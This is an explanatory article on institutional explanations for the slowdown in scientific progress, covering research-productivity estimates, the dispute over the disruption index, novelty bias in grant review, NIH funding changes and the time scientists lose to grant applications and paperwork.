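# Institutional explanations for slowing science: funding, incentives and administrative burden

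## The measured slowdown and the three kinds of explanation

Institutional explanations for slowing science trace disappointing research output to the way societies fund, staff, judge and regulate research. They start from the observation that research has grown for generations, while living standards, crop yields and life expectancy have improved at a steady pace at best. *Below the Surface* (Sobkowicz, 2026) cites an estimate that the number of scientific publications has risen by about 4% a year over the modern era, doubling every 17 years.

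Many economists conclude that new ideas are getting harder to find. Institutional explanations attribute at least part of the slowdown to cautious grant panels, weeks lost to applications, careers that start late, and slow approvals. The distinction matters for policy because a government can change grant rules but not the difficulty of the next discovery. It also affects what to expect from AI researchers, meaning AI systems that carry out most steps of a research project with little human direction. These systems would face the same hard problems as people, but might not face the same administrative burden.

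### Research productivity

The best-known measurement comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. They divide the output of new ideas by the effort that went into finding them:

research productivity = growth rate ÷ effective researchers

The growth rate is the yearly percentage rise in income, harvests or chip density, on the convention that each new idea improves things by a percentage rather than a fixed amount. The number of effective researchers is research spending divided by the wage of a skilled worker, which is roughly the number of skilled people the money could have hired. Without that division, productivity would seem to fall just because salaries rise as an economy gets richer.

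Moore's law is the regularity that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. That is growth of about 35% a year, a rate Bloom and colleagues treat as constant from 1971 to 2014. Over the same years, the effective number of researchers working on chips rose 18-fold, according to an earlier working paper under the same title, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017). Research productivity, the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers, therefore fell 18-fold, or 6.8% a year. The figure depends on whose spending is counted, and the working paper's other estimates for the industry range from 8-fold to 26-fold.

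The percentage convention does a lot of work here. By transistors added, the average chip researcher of 2014 achieved vastly more than one in 1971, and Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Medicine offers a check, because there they count absolute gains (new drugs, years of life saved) instead of percentages. Productivity falls there too. The working paper's results, by area:

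| Output | Period | Change in research productivity |
|---|---|---|
| US economy, total factor productivity | 1930s–2000s | 41-fold fall |
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 18-fold fall |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 12- to 52-fold fall |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | 6- to 19-fold fall |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 4- to 12-fold fall |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | from a 4-fold fall to a 1.7-fold rise |
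| New drugs approved in the US | 1970–2014 | 5-fold fall |
| Years of life saved, all cancers | 1975–2006 | 1.2- to 5-fold fall |
| Years of life saved, breast cancer | 1975–2006 | 8- to 23-fold fall |
| Years of life saved, heart disease | 1968–2011 | 5- to 25-fold fall |
| Sales of listed US firms | three decades | 9-fold fall |

The ranges for crops depend on whether research effort includes crop protection or only seeds, and the ranges for diseases depend on whether effort is measured by all publications or only clinical trials. Cotton is an exception to the decline, and cancer research became more productive until the mid-1980s, then less productive. Research productivity declined in more than 85% of the listed firms sampled.

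Total factor productivity is the part of economic output that more labour and more capital do not account for. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, its growth rate fell by less than half while research effort rose 23-fold, which together give the 41-fold fall in economy-wide research productivity. That is a decline of a little over 5% a year, which halves research productivity about every 13 years. Most of the fall therefore comes from effort rising without growth speeding up. Perhaps faster growth should not have been expected, since twice as many people may partly duplicate one another's work. Bloom and colleagues consider an adjustment for this that they call extreme, halving the growth rate of effort, and the fall is then about ninefold, which is still large.

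These numbers do not measure university science. The economy-wide input is mostly company research and development, and the series also includes software, music, books and films. Many institutional complaints are about laboratories that depend on public grants, and trouble there would affect the growth figures only indirectly and after a delay. Growth may also fall short for reasons that arise after the discovery, as *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* argues.

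### The disruption index and the dispute over it

For academic research the usual yardstick is the disruption index, or CD index, which relies on the habits of later authors. When a paper overturns its field, later authors cite it and stop citing the work it built on. When it consolidates the field, they cite both together. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, write the formula out:

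CD = (F − B) ÷ (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and R is the number that cite its references but not the paper. The count usually stops five years after publication, and the result lies between −1 (fully consolidating) and 1 (fully disruptive).

Suppose a paper cites two older works. Over the next five years, five papers cite it but neither older work, two cite both it and one of the older works, and three cite only the older works. Its index is (5 − 2) ÷ (5 + 2 + 3) = 0.3.

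In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in the journal *Nature* that the average index had dropped steeply across 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. Sobkowicz puts the falls at around 90% for papers between 1945 and 2010 and 80% for patents between 1980 and 2010. The number of highly disruptive works stayed roughly stable, so they became a smaller share of a much larger literature.

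Now suppose the database has lost the example paper's reference list. With no recorded references for other papers to cite, B and R drop to zero. All seven papers that cite the example paper now count toward F, and its index rises from 0.3 to 7 ÷ 7 = 1. *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) notes that the index tends to inflate the scores of papers with very few recorded references.

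Holst and colleagues argue that this error produced the decline. A bug in plotting software left about 970,000 papers and 142,000 patents with an index of exactly 1 out of the original charts, but the averages still included them. In SciSciNet, an open database they used in place of the proprietary Web of Science, 97% of the papers with an index of 1 had no recorded references. When they opened 100 such papers and 100 such patents, they found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did cite earlier work. As record-keeping improved over the decades, the share of these faulty entries shrank, and the average index fell with it. When they removed the works with an index of 1, the decline almost vanished for papers and became much smaller for patents.

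The original team, Park, Leahey and Funk, replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025). They object to the substitute database, a fifth of which they identify as editorials, obituaries, reviews and other material that by its nature cites nothing. Of the critics' 100 sampled papers, 48 also appear in Web of Science, and 45 of those have their references recorded correctly there. Some famous papers do cite nothing, including Gabor's on holography. Most importantly, the team removed every paper without references from the critics' own data and still found a decline of about 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. That decline is larger than the shift towards citing older papers over the same period and about half the size of the growth in teams.

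Both sides may be interpreting much the same remaining decline. After applying the critics' statistical correction, Park and colleagues estimate that the index for papers fell by 0.082. That drop would look nearly flat on a chart running from −1 to 1, but most papers score so close to zero that a gain of the same size would lift a mid-ranked paper to the 93rd percentile. It is also nearly as large as the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one. Almost any trend in a sample of 22 million papers will be statistically significant, so significance is little help in judging whether the decline is large.

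Reference lists have also grown longer, so more later papers are counted in R and B, which pushes the index towards zero whatever the paper's merit. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025) raised this objection in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*. According to The Economist, their reanalysis suggested that disruption may even have risen between 2005 and 2015. For patents, Macher, Rutzer and Weder (2023) argued in *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* that citations missing from the data exaggerated the decline. After they restored the older references, a more modest decline remained, with a rebound in highly disruptive patents after 2008.

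*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes that last result in an inventory of 105 studies, most of which report a decline. The tally is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Three of the inventory's five authors also wrote the disputed article. Many of the studies apply the same index to the same few databases, so a shared fault would affect dozens of them at once. The inventory also lists the critique by Holst and colleagues as finding a significant decline. Studies that don't rely on citations are better evidence. One, based on the wording of US patents, found that disruptive potential had fallen by 2010 to about a quarter of its peak. Others track car models, Japanese woodblock prints or how often a rival displaces an industry's leading firm, which have little bearing on laboratories.

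*Nature* published the critique and the reply on the same day, 12 August 2026. By then the critics had softened their title to say that artefacts "can partially drive" the decline, although their university, the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB), still says in a statement that almost the entire decline disappears after correction. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, called the remaining decline large. The average paper has probably become somewhat less disruptive, but a 90% decline may not have happened, so it is not a safe basis for an institutional theory.

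### Three kinds of explanation

Neither measure contains a cause. The candidates fall into three groups.

Intrinsic difficulty is the part of the slowdown that would remain however well people organised science, because the remaining problems are harder. The crude version of this explanation is that the big discoveries are behind us. Sobkowicz recalls that Albert Michelson and Lord Kelvin made such predictions about physics just before its most revolutionary period. Nicholas Rescher gave a more careful version in 1978, arguing that plenty remains to be found but that each further advance costs exponentially more.

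The burden of knowledge is the growing amount a person must learn before reaching the frontier of a field. In the economist Benjamin Jones's model, this burden leads researchers to specialise, start later and work in teams. Reform cannot reduce how much has already been discovered, but universities decide how long training takes, so reform may be able to ease part of the burden.

Institutional friction is any loss of research output that comes from rules, incentives or organisation rather than from the problem under study. Much of the evidence comes from American biomedicine, where the National Institutes of Health (NIH) awards grants to a principal investigator, the scientist who leads the project and is responsible for it. The R01 is its standard large grant for an independent project, and NIH statistics on "R01-equivalent" grants cover the R01 and the other grant types it counts with it.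 The success rate is the share of applications that are funded. If the panels that choose among applications reject bold proposals, that is institutional friction. So is needless delay at an ethics board, the committee that must approve research on people before it starts (in the United States, an institutional review board, or IRB). Jay Bhattacharya and Mikko Packalen's theory that citation counts draw scientists towards established topics describes a friction caused by incentives. Another is a lack of reward for replication, which means repeating a study with new data to see whether its result holds.

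More than one kind of explanation can account for the same symptom. A scientist who first runs a laboratory at 43 may have needed that long to learn the field, or may have spent years waiting for a grant. Teams may be large because scientists are specialised, or because funders prefer large projects.

The exceptions in the disruption literature offer a slight hint about the cause of the slowdown. Wu and colleagues list studies that found disruption rising in fetal surgery and, after 2014, in AI research. Fetal surgeons presumably deal with much the same funders, journals and ethics boards as other surgeons. Rules shared by all of medicine cannot explain why disruption rose in one young speciality, but a fresh supply of unsolved and tractable problems could.

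### Why a constant friction cannot explain a decline

Applications, committees and impatient deans are old complaints. To account for a slowdown, they must have got worse. A version of the growth model that Bloom and colleagues discuss makes the point exact. In it, research productivity depends on the stock of ideas already found, A, and falls as that stock grows. Add a friction that wastes a share f of all research effort:

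research productivity = (1 − f) × α × A^(−β)

Here α is a constant and β measures how quickly discovery gets harder. The rate at which productivity changes is then

change in productivity = −β × (growth rate of A) + (growth rate of 1 − f)

If f stays the same from year to year, the last term is zero. Suppose friction wastes 40% of all effort in both 1971 and 2014. At any given stock of ideas, productivity is then 60% of what it could be. A fall from 100 to 5.6 becomes a fall from 60 to 3.3, and both are 18-fold. Constant friction lowers productivity by a fixed proportion, which is called a level effect. Friction has a trend effect, making productivity decline over time, only if it worsens.

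The 41-fold fall in research productivity across the US economy is hard to explain by institutional friction alone. A system that wasted nothing in the 1930s would have to waste nearly 98% of its effort by the 2000s. Even a rise in waste from nothing to half of all effort would account for only a factor of two, or a bit under a fifth of the decline on a logarithmic scale.

Level effects can still matter a lot. Eliminating 40% waste would immediately raise output per researcher by two thirds. If productivity then continued to fall at 5% a year, the gain would disappear in about ten years, but society would keep the discoveries made in the meantime.

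Some theories can pass the test even if the rule they blame has not changed, because the loss it causes can still grow. A panel that has always preferred familiar topics may do little harm in a small field and much more in a crowded one. A fixed number of grants wastes more time as the number of applicants grows. A system that discourages people from opening new fields could, over decades, leave everyone working in exhausted ones, which would look like a higher β in the formula and be mistaken for intrinsic difficulty. An institutional explanation of the decline therefore needs either a friction that has measurably grown or a reason why an old one now does more harm.

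## How grant panels choose projects, and whether they avoid risk

Panel caution could pass that test whether or not reviewers have become more cautious over the decades. Much depends on how a panel turns reviewers' opinions into funding decisions.

### How scores become awards

NIH sends each application to a study section, a committee of scientists who work in or near the applicant's field. Up to three members read it closely and give it a preliminary score. Based on those scores, the committee has traditionally set aside 40% to 50% of applications without discussion. It discusses the rest at a meeting, and members then privately score each one from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). NIH averages the scores from all voting members into an overall impact score (Cobb 2026, *NIH Proposes Changes to Peer Review Reporting Outcomes*). Many applications also receive a percentile, which ranks them against others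 that the same committee reviewed. A percentile of 10 means an application ranked ahead of about 90% of those others.

The NIH institute that would fund the work makes the final decision. Until the end of 2025, about half of the institutes used a payline, or cut-off score, according to FASEB, a federation of biology societies. *National Institutes of Health Changes to Funding Paylines* (2025), Virginia Tech's guidance for its researchers, says these institutes funded nearly all proposals that met the cut-off.

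Averaging reviewers' scores puts proposals that divide reviewers at a disadvantage. If three of five reviewers love a proposal's idea and two expect it to fail, the proposal can end up with a lower average score than a sensible extension of earlier work.

| Proposal | Scores (1 is best) | Average | Cut-off at 3.0 | Cut-off at 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 2, 2, 3 | 2.2 | Funded | Funded |
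| B | 1, 1, 1, 5, 6 | 2.8 | Funded | Rejected |

Both proposals get funded when money is plentiful, but only A does when it is tight, even though three of the five reviewers gave B a 1, the best possible score. Ranking by the median score instead of the average would put B first, because its median is 1 and A's is 2.

Rejecting proposal B, which three reviewers liked and two scored badly, is a mistake only if the enthusiasts are right often enough, or if success would be large enough to make up for the failures. Research results are uneven. Among more than 130,000 NIH grants that the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha studied, papers from the median grant had gathered 116 citations, while the mean was 291, so a minority of grants accounted for much of the total. A funder with thousands of projects can accept many failures in return for a few large successes. But the two bad scores may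 also mean that two reviewers noticed a flaw that the other three missed.

### Whether reviewers penalise novelty

Bias against novelty is hard to prove because nobody knows how good a rejected project would have been. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) got closer than most by running an experiment inside a real grant competition at an American medical school. They recruited 142 researchers from the school and gave each one 15 proposals on endocrine disease, randomly assigned from a pool of 150. Reviewers and applicants did not know each other's names. The reviewers gave 2,130 scores in total, on a scale where 10 was best.

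To measure novelty, the team hired a librarian to tag every proposal with standard medical keywords. They then calculated the share of each proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the published literature. After adjusting for topic, the applicant's record and the proposal's format, they estimated that moving from the least to the most novel proposal lowered the score by 2.67 points. The most novel fifth of proposals accounted for most of this penalty. Among more conventional proposals, a little extra novelty raised the score.

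The result depends heavily on those adjustments. Without them, the penalty shrinks to 0.25 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Boudreau and colleagues take this as a sign that hidden differences between proposals did not create the penalty, since adding controls generally made it larger. It also means that novel proposals did not, on the whole, receive visibly lower scores. The team randomly assigned reviewers to proposals but could not randomize how novel the proposals were, so it could not rule out that very novel ideas really are worse on average.

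The random assignment gives firmer support to a different finding, that reviewers are harsher on work close to their own. Those furthest from a proposal's subject scored it about one point higher than the closest experts. Ranking the proposals only by the closest expert's score would have moved each one by an average of 32 places out of 150. A highly specialised committee may therefore give low marks to good work, though NIH's percentiles partly correct for this by comparing applications within one committee.

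The European Research Council (ERC) is a harder test of panel caution because, when it opened in 2007, it told its reviewers to look for "high risk/high gain" science. Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2022), in *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research*, examined a sample of 10,036 applications from the ERC's first seven years. They had no access to the proposals, so they judged applicants by their papers from the previous five years. They counted an applicant as novel if at least one of those papers was in the top 1% of its field for novelty, meaning that its reference list combined journals that earlier papers had not cited together.

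Applicants who had written a novel paper were less likely to win a grant, even among those who had also written some of the most cited papers in their fields. The gap was larger for people early in their careers. Workload may be part of the reason. In the first round, each panel reviews 100 to 200 short proposals and advances slightly more than a fifth. Hurried reviewers may rely on citation counts and journal prestige, and novel papers tend to appear in less prestigious journals and take longer to be cited.

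A viewpoint article in Science|Business, a research-policy news service, defended the panels with examples of pioneering projects, including a prototype quantum internet that ERC grantees began. These examples show that the ERC funds some bold work, but not how bold applicants fare against everyone else. A better objection is that applicants' past papers are a rough guide to what they now propose. Veugelers and colleagues seem to have partly accepted this, because the title of the journal version, *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research* (2025), has "novel" where the working paper had "risky".

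Studies of other funders have mostly found the same. *Does It Pay to Do Novel Science?* (2021) reports that scientists who do novel research were more likely than others to apply to a leading Swiss programme, but received lower ratings and were less likely to be funded. Veugelers and colleagues cite a study of more than 18,000 Australian proposals in which the more interdisciplinary ones did worse. Nearly all of these studies define novelty as an unusual combination of keywords, journals or fields. Some of the work they count as novel may just be odd, and reviewers would be right to mark that down.

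### Whether the scores predict results

Grant panels can evidently recognise some projects that will produce highly cited papers, which is evidence against the view that they reward only safe work. Li and Agha (2015) studied 137,215 R01 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. They compared grants reviewed by the same committee in the same year, and adjusted for each applicant's publications, earlier grants and institution. A percentile score ten points worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer papers, and 22% fewer papers among the most cited 0.1% of their year. The sample contains no rejected applications, so the study cannot show whether panels turned away even better ones.

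*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (2016) reanalyzed the 102,740 grants in the same data with percentiles of 20 or better. Among these grants, the percentile accounted for only about 1% of the variation in output. An earlier study of 1,492 grants from NIH's heart and lung institute had found no correlation between percentile and output.

The 15% and the 1% are compatible because a sample this large can clearly show an average difference between grants with good and excellent scores, even when that difference is tiny compared with the variation between individual grants. Panels can tell strong applications from weaker ones on average, but they have little ability to predict which of two strong applications will achieve more. The payline falls among these strong applications.

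### Funding people for longer

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large private funder in the United States, chooses scientists instead of projects. It now supports them for seven years at a time and puts less weight on preliminary data than most funders do. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared 73 Hughes investigators with similar scientists who relied on NIH. The institute tolerates early failure and lets its investigators change direction. NIH grants had shorter review cycles and aims fixed in advance, and NIH made little allowance for failure when renewing them.

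Hughes funding is estimated to have raised a scientist's output of papers by 39% and roughly doubled the number in the most cited 1%. The Hughes investigators also produced more flops, and the keywords on their papers became more novel. An increase in both hits and flops is consistent with taking larger risks, and is harder to explain by extra money or talent alone.

The Hughes institute picks people who are already outstanding, so its investigators might have outperformed other scientists even without the appointment. Azoulay and colleagues drew their comparison group from 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes and gave more weight to those whose records most resembled the Hughes investigators'. They also compared each scientist's work before and after the appointment date, which removes the effect of any constant difference in ability. These methods could not account for information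 that the selectors had but the researchers lacked, such as an experiment that was starting to work just as the appointment came up. Azoulay and colleagues acknowledged that they could not fully separate the effect of how Hughes chooses people from the effect of how it treats them afterwards.

ERC grants are also large and run for five years, but Veugelers and colleagues found no significant rise in novelty among established scientists who won one. Early-career winners did more novel work afterwards only in comparison with applicants rejected in the final round, partly because those applicants cut back on novel work. A long grant may do little to encourage novelty unless the funder also tolerates failure when deciding on renewal.

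### Lotteries, fast grants and official discretion

If reviewers can hardly distinguish strong proposals from very strong ones, a funder could use a partial lottery, in which reviewers reject the weak proposals and the funder draws winners at random from the rest. The Health Research Council of New Zealand does this with its Explorer Grants, and the British Academy has tried it with small grants in the humanities and social sciences. A proposal that divides reviewers would then have the same chance as one they all like, provided its critics did not keep it out of the draw. Reviewers would only have to judge whether each proposal is sound. Published results from these schemes mostly cover who applies, who wins and whether applicants accept the method, and so far offer little evidence on whether lottery winners discover more.

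Another option is to make decisions faster. Fast Grants, a private programme for Covid-19 research that opened in April 2020, promised decisions within 48 hours. In a survey by its founders, 64% of the recipients who answered said the work would not have happened without the grant. The survey had no comparison group, and recipients have a reason to speak well of their funder. It is decent evidence that scientists were short of quick money, but it provides little evidence that quick decisions pick better projects.

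A funder can also let its own staff overrule or bypass the panel, but staff can be as cautious as panels. The US National Science Foundation once had a programme of small exploratory grants that officials could award without outside review. Veugelers and colleagues describe a 2013 evaluation that found officials routinely used only a small part of the money available, even though some of the grants had transformative results.

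Only about 1% of the NIH grants in Li and Agha's sample had percentiles worse than 50, and staff had almost certainly made exceptions to the panels' ranking to fund them. These grants earned more citations than expected from their scores. Staff may choose better when they make a few exceptions that they feel strongly about than when every award is a judgement call.

### NIH's new selection rules

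In November 2025, NIH announced a Unified Funding Strategy that bans paylines and took effect with the January 2026 review round (NIH, 2025). Institute directors must instead weigh peer review together with their own priorities, the available budget and the distribution of money across regions and investigators. In a joint post, institute directors accept that applicants may now find it harder to estimate their chances from scores alone, but they say that many institutes already worked this way (NIH, 2026).

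In August 2026, NIH made a further proposal, under which applicants and staff would see the overall result of peer review as one of a few broad categories. NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026) criticises paylines for placing too much emphasis on numerical scores, and invites comments until 13 October. Reviewers' written critiques, their scores on individual criteria and the summary of the panel's discussion would all stay, according to NIH's *Your Feedback Wanted on Proposed Changes to Reporting Peer Review Outcomes* (2026).

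Supporters deny that the approach downgrades expert opinion. Jon Lorsch, who oversees NIH's outside grants, argued in a webinar (NIH, 2026) that it makes peer review more important. The agency's leaders also present it as a way to reward risk-taking and the ideas of younger scientists. The evidence on scores gives them a reasonable case. If small differences in percentile predict almost nothing, a rigid cutoff between the 12th and 13th percentiles makes little sense. An official who reads the critiques of a proposal like B can see that three reviewers were excited, which isn't visible in the average score.

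One concern is that officials might also use their discretion for other purposes. Vergano (2026), in *Why U.S. science funding needs reform*, reports that NIH unexpectedly terminated nearly 5,900 grants in 2025. He also describes a doctoral student, Michael Green, whose grant officer gave him a week to remove "any DEI language" (diversity, equity and inclusion) from his project but could not tell him what that meant. Green's difficulties began before the new strategy, so it did not cause them, but they give applicants reason to fear that wider discretion will lead to a new kind of caution, about wording and topic.

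A change in accounting may matter more for risky projects than the end of paylines. NIH used to pay for most grants one year at a time. It must now set aside the full cost of most new multi-year awards at the start, according to an opinion piece in The Scientist (2026). A four-year grant of $250,000 a year takes $1 million out of the current budget instead of $250,000. NIH also has to keep making yearly payments on older grants, so it can afford fewer new ones until those commitments run out, in two or three years by the article's estimate. The success rate for R01-equivalent grants fell from 18.7% to 13.0% in a single year, according to NIH's *Fiscal Year 2025 By the Numbers*, and the agency says it probably made fewer awards partly because of up-front funding.

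Up-front funding protects a project from later budget cuts. It does not make the grant longer or its aims looser, so it does not bring grants closer to the Hughes model. In the meantime the cut-off for funding is tighter, with or without a formal payline, and B loses to A when the cut-off is tight.

### Old caution and tighter budgets

None of these studies tracks reviewers' attitudes across decades. Li and Agha pooled nearly thirty years of grants, and the ERC study covers only seven years. The complaint that panels avoid risk is old. A 2012 review quoted by Veugelers and colleagues concluded that most earlier research had found peer review inherently conservative. There is some reason to think panels have always been somewhat averse to risk, but little to suggest they have become more so since the 1980s.

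Even if panels' bias against novelty stays constant, it can exclude a larger share of deserving novel proposals as success rates fall. *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2012), an early version of the medical-school experiment, estimated that one standard deviation of extra novelty worsened a proposal's rank by 4.5 percentile points. If a funder supports the top 30% of applications, novel proposals that deserve a rank between 25.5 and 30 miss out. These make up 15% of the novel proposals that deserve funding, assuming they are evenly spread. If the funder supports only the top 13%, the same penalty excludes those between 8.5 and 13, or 35%.

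This calculation is rough because it applies an average from one competition to a whole system. It suggests that the share of deserving novel proposals that pass review would fall from 85% to 65%, a drop of about a quarter. Even if all progress came from such proposals, that loss would be small compared with an 18-fold or 41-fold fall in research productivity.

Comparisons of submitted applications omit the proposals that scientists never write. Early-career scientists who reached the ERC's final round and lost went on to do less novel work, and Veugelers and colleagues cautiously suggest that they had learned that risk-taking goes unrewarded. If enough scientists conclude this before they first apply, panels will have few bold proposals to reject, and the comparisons will understate how much bold research is lost.

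## Time lost to grant applications and administration

Scientists spend working time on grant applications, and most applicants get no money. The winners must then give their funder budgets, safety plans and progress reports. Competition for scarce grants drives the time spent on proposals, while rules and accounting drive much of the other administrative time, so the two losses need different remedies.

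### Competition for grants as a contest

If each proposal takes 38 days to write (an Australian average), and a grant lets its winner do extra research equivalent to 300 days of a scientist's work (a hypothetical figure), the time spent on proposals for each grant awarded depends mostly on the number of unsuccessful applicants.

| Success rate | Proposals per grant | Days spent on the winning proposal | Days spent on losing proposals | Days of research left over |
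|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 38 | 38 | 224 |
| 25% | 4 | 38 | 114 | 148 |
| 13% | 7.7 | 38 | 254 | 8 |

Even at a 13% success rate, a researcher who considers only their own odds still has reason to apply, because a 13% chance of gaining 300 days is worth 39 days on average and the proposal takes 38. But together, the applicants spend almost as much time on proposals as the grant was going to produce.

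The table assumes that every proposal takes the same effort. In Gross and Bergstrom (2019), in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, applicants decide for themselves how hard to try. The model borrows from the economic theory of contests, in which people make costly bids for a limited number of prizes. It works like this:

1. Each scientist has an idea of scientific value v. The funder cannot observe v and can pay for only a share p of the applicants.
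2. Each scientist chooses how strong a proposal to write. Stronger proposals take more research time, but a good idea is easier to write up convincingly than a poor one. That is why proposals tell the funder anything useful.
3. Writing sharpens the idea, so the scientist recovers a fraction k of the cost.
4. A winner gains v, plus a private reward v₀, such as promotion or prestige, that does nothing for science.
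5. Everyone picks the proposal strength that gives them the highest payoff, given what everyone else is doing.

payoff = (v₀ + v) × chance of funding − (1 − k) × cost of writing

The simplest case is a panel that ranks proposals perfectly and can fund 15 of 100 applicants. The best 15 must write proposals so strong that the sixteenth would gain nothing by matching them, because the effort required would equal the value of the grant. The winners come out ahead only because their ideas are worth more than the sixteenth applicant's and take less effort to write up, and this net gain is all that science gets from the programme. When a funder makes very few awards in a large field, the best unsuccessful applicant is nearly as good as the winners, so the net gain almost disappears.

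In their main illustration, Gross and Bergstrom assume that mediocre ideas are common and excellent ones rare. If the review panel is perfect and there are no private rewards, they calculate that the wasted time equals 58% of the value of the funded science when 45% of applicants win, 78% when 15% win and 95% when 1% win. They did not take the inputs from data, so the rise in waste as success rates fall is more informative than the exact percentages.

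Gross and Bergstrom find that when awards are very scarce, an imperfect review panel wastes less of applicants' effort than a perfect one. With a perfect panel, weaker applicants can tell that they would lose and don't apply, so nobody writes a losing proposal. Real panels make mistakes, which leads more people to apply. But mistakes also discourage strong applicants from polishing their proposals further, since doing so barely improves their odds.

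Private rewards for winning grants increase the effort that applicants put in without changing who wins. When few applicants succeed, these rewards can make a grant programme a net loss for science, in which case the funder would do better to give the money to researchers at random. Universities that promote people for winning grants, partly because grants bring overhead payments, add to this problem.

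The model also supports partial lotteries as a way to reduce waste, separately from any argument about fairness to unusual ideas. If a funder draws winners at random from the best 45% of proposals, the waste per grant is the same as if it had funded all 45%, however few win. However, the average quality of funded projects is lower. In the perfect-panel illustration, with money for 15% of applicants, the lottery funds projects worth 0.66 on average instead of 0.81, but the value left per grant after subtracting the waste is 0.28, compared with 0.18 under direct competition.

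Gross and Bergstrom knew of no direct comparison between the two systems when they wrote. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* later linked a lottery in a German funding programme with a lower estimated cost.

Some evidence supports the model's less obvious prediction, that shorter forms save little time because competition determines how much effort applicants put in. In 2014 Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council halved the length of its project-grant application, and researchers then spent more time on their proposals. Two divisions of the US National Science Foundation (NSF) switched to a two-stage process in 2012, partly to reduce the workload. The total workload hardly changed, and the divisions later dropped the process.

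Applicants to a smaller Australian programme spent about seven days on average on a short proposal and had a decision within six to eight weeks, according to *Streamlined research funding using short proposals and accelerated peer review*. The typical grant was only about AU$60,000 to AU$75,000, so this is consistent with the model, which predicts less effort for a smaller prize. Between 6% and 16% of eligible applicants won, so applicants collectively still spent very roughly 50 to 130 days writing proposals for each grant awarded.

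### How much time proposals take

The 38 days in the example are the average working time spent on a new proposal, according to a survey by Herbert and colleagues (2013) of applicants to the same Australian council. Resubmitted proposals took 28 working days on average. At about 230 working days a year, a thousand new proposals would take 165 researcher-years. *Can't We Do Better?*, which reports the survey's results, also describes a survey of American psychologists and astronomers, whose average proposal took 15 days of the lead scientist's time and 7 days of a colleague's.

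NIH receives far more than a thousand. The figures below, from NIH, cover all research project grants, a category made up mostly of R01-equivalents.

| Fiscal year | Applications | Awards | Success rate | Applications per award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 51,883 | 11,052 | 21.3% | 4.7 |
| 2024 | 55,418 | 10,265 | 18.5% | 5.4 |
| 2025 | 62,592 | 8,161 | 13.0% | 7.7 |

If an NIH application takes between 22 days, as in the American survey, and 38 days, as in the Australian one, the 2025 applications required about 6,000 to 10,000 researcher-years. Well over 5,000 of those went into proposals that NIH turned down. These figures are rough because neither survey covered NIH applicants as a group. The estimate of change over time is more reliable. Even if each application took no longer to write than before, the application work per award rose by more than 60% in two years.

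Up-front funding probably explains part of the drop in awards, but applications also rose by 21% over the same two years. Applicants who face worse odds have good reason to apply more often. In the survey of psychologists and astronomers, the time spent on a proposal was unrelated to whether it won, but people who submitted more proposals received more money.

*Peer Review, Program Officers and Science Funding* compares applying for grants to the prisoner's dilemma, where each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off. If all scientists applied half as often, they would win about the same amount of money and save a lot of time, but no one gains by cutting back alone. Something similar happened at the NSF in the 2000s, when proposals rose by 40% from 2001 and the success rate fell from 27% in 2002 to between 20% and 22% in 2004–2008.

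Some proposal writing surely does force scientists to think their projects through, which is its usual defence, and those who would have had to plan the project anyway lose less time than these totals suggest. But in Gross and Bergstrom's contest model, this benefit makes surprisingly little difference. In their illustrations, it offsets a third of the effort of writing. Their equations imply that applicants then put in one and a half times as much effort, so the part that isn't offset is as large as it would have been without any benefit. Real applicants may not adjust so precisely, but in a tight competition they are likely to keep writing well past the point where it improves the research.

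### What the 42% figure measures

The statistic that scientists lose 42% of their research time to paperwork dominates American discussion of the subject. It comes from the Federal Demonstration Partnership (FDP), through which federal agencies and research institutions try to reduce the administrative work attached to grants. The FDP invited 23,325 grant-holding faculty members to its 2005 survey, and 6,081 responded (Rockwell, 2009, *The FDP Faculty Burden Survey*). In 2012 it invited 53,428 principal investigators and analysed 13,453 responses. *2012 Faculty Workload Survey* (Schneider, Ness and colleagues, 2014) asked these respondents to divide the time they spent on federally funded research in the 2010–11 academic year into five categories.

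| Activity | Share of time on federal research |
|---|---|
| Active research, including reading, experiments, analysis and publishing | 58% |
| Writing proposals and their budgets | 15% |
| Administration before the award, such as approvals and security plans | 6–7% |
| Administration after the award, such as purchasing, staffing and compliance | 14% |
| Progress and final reports | 7–8% |

The 42% figure covers everything except active research. More than a third of it is proposal writing, which results at least as much from competition as from regulation. Some of the rest, such as hiring staff and buying equipment, would exist even without federal rules.

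The figure is also a share of only the time spent on federal projects. Respondents spent about half their working time on research, and federal projects took up about 73% of that. Multiplying the three averages gives roughly 15% of all working time. The same calculation puts writing federal proposals at about 6%. Faculty at leading US universities reported a similar share in a separate survey that Gross and Bergstrom cite, spending 8% of their total time, or 19% of their research time, on grant proposals of all kinds.

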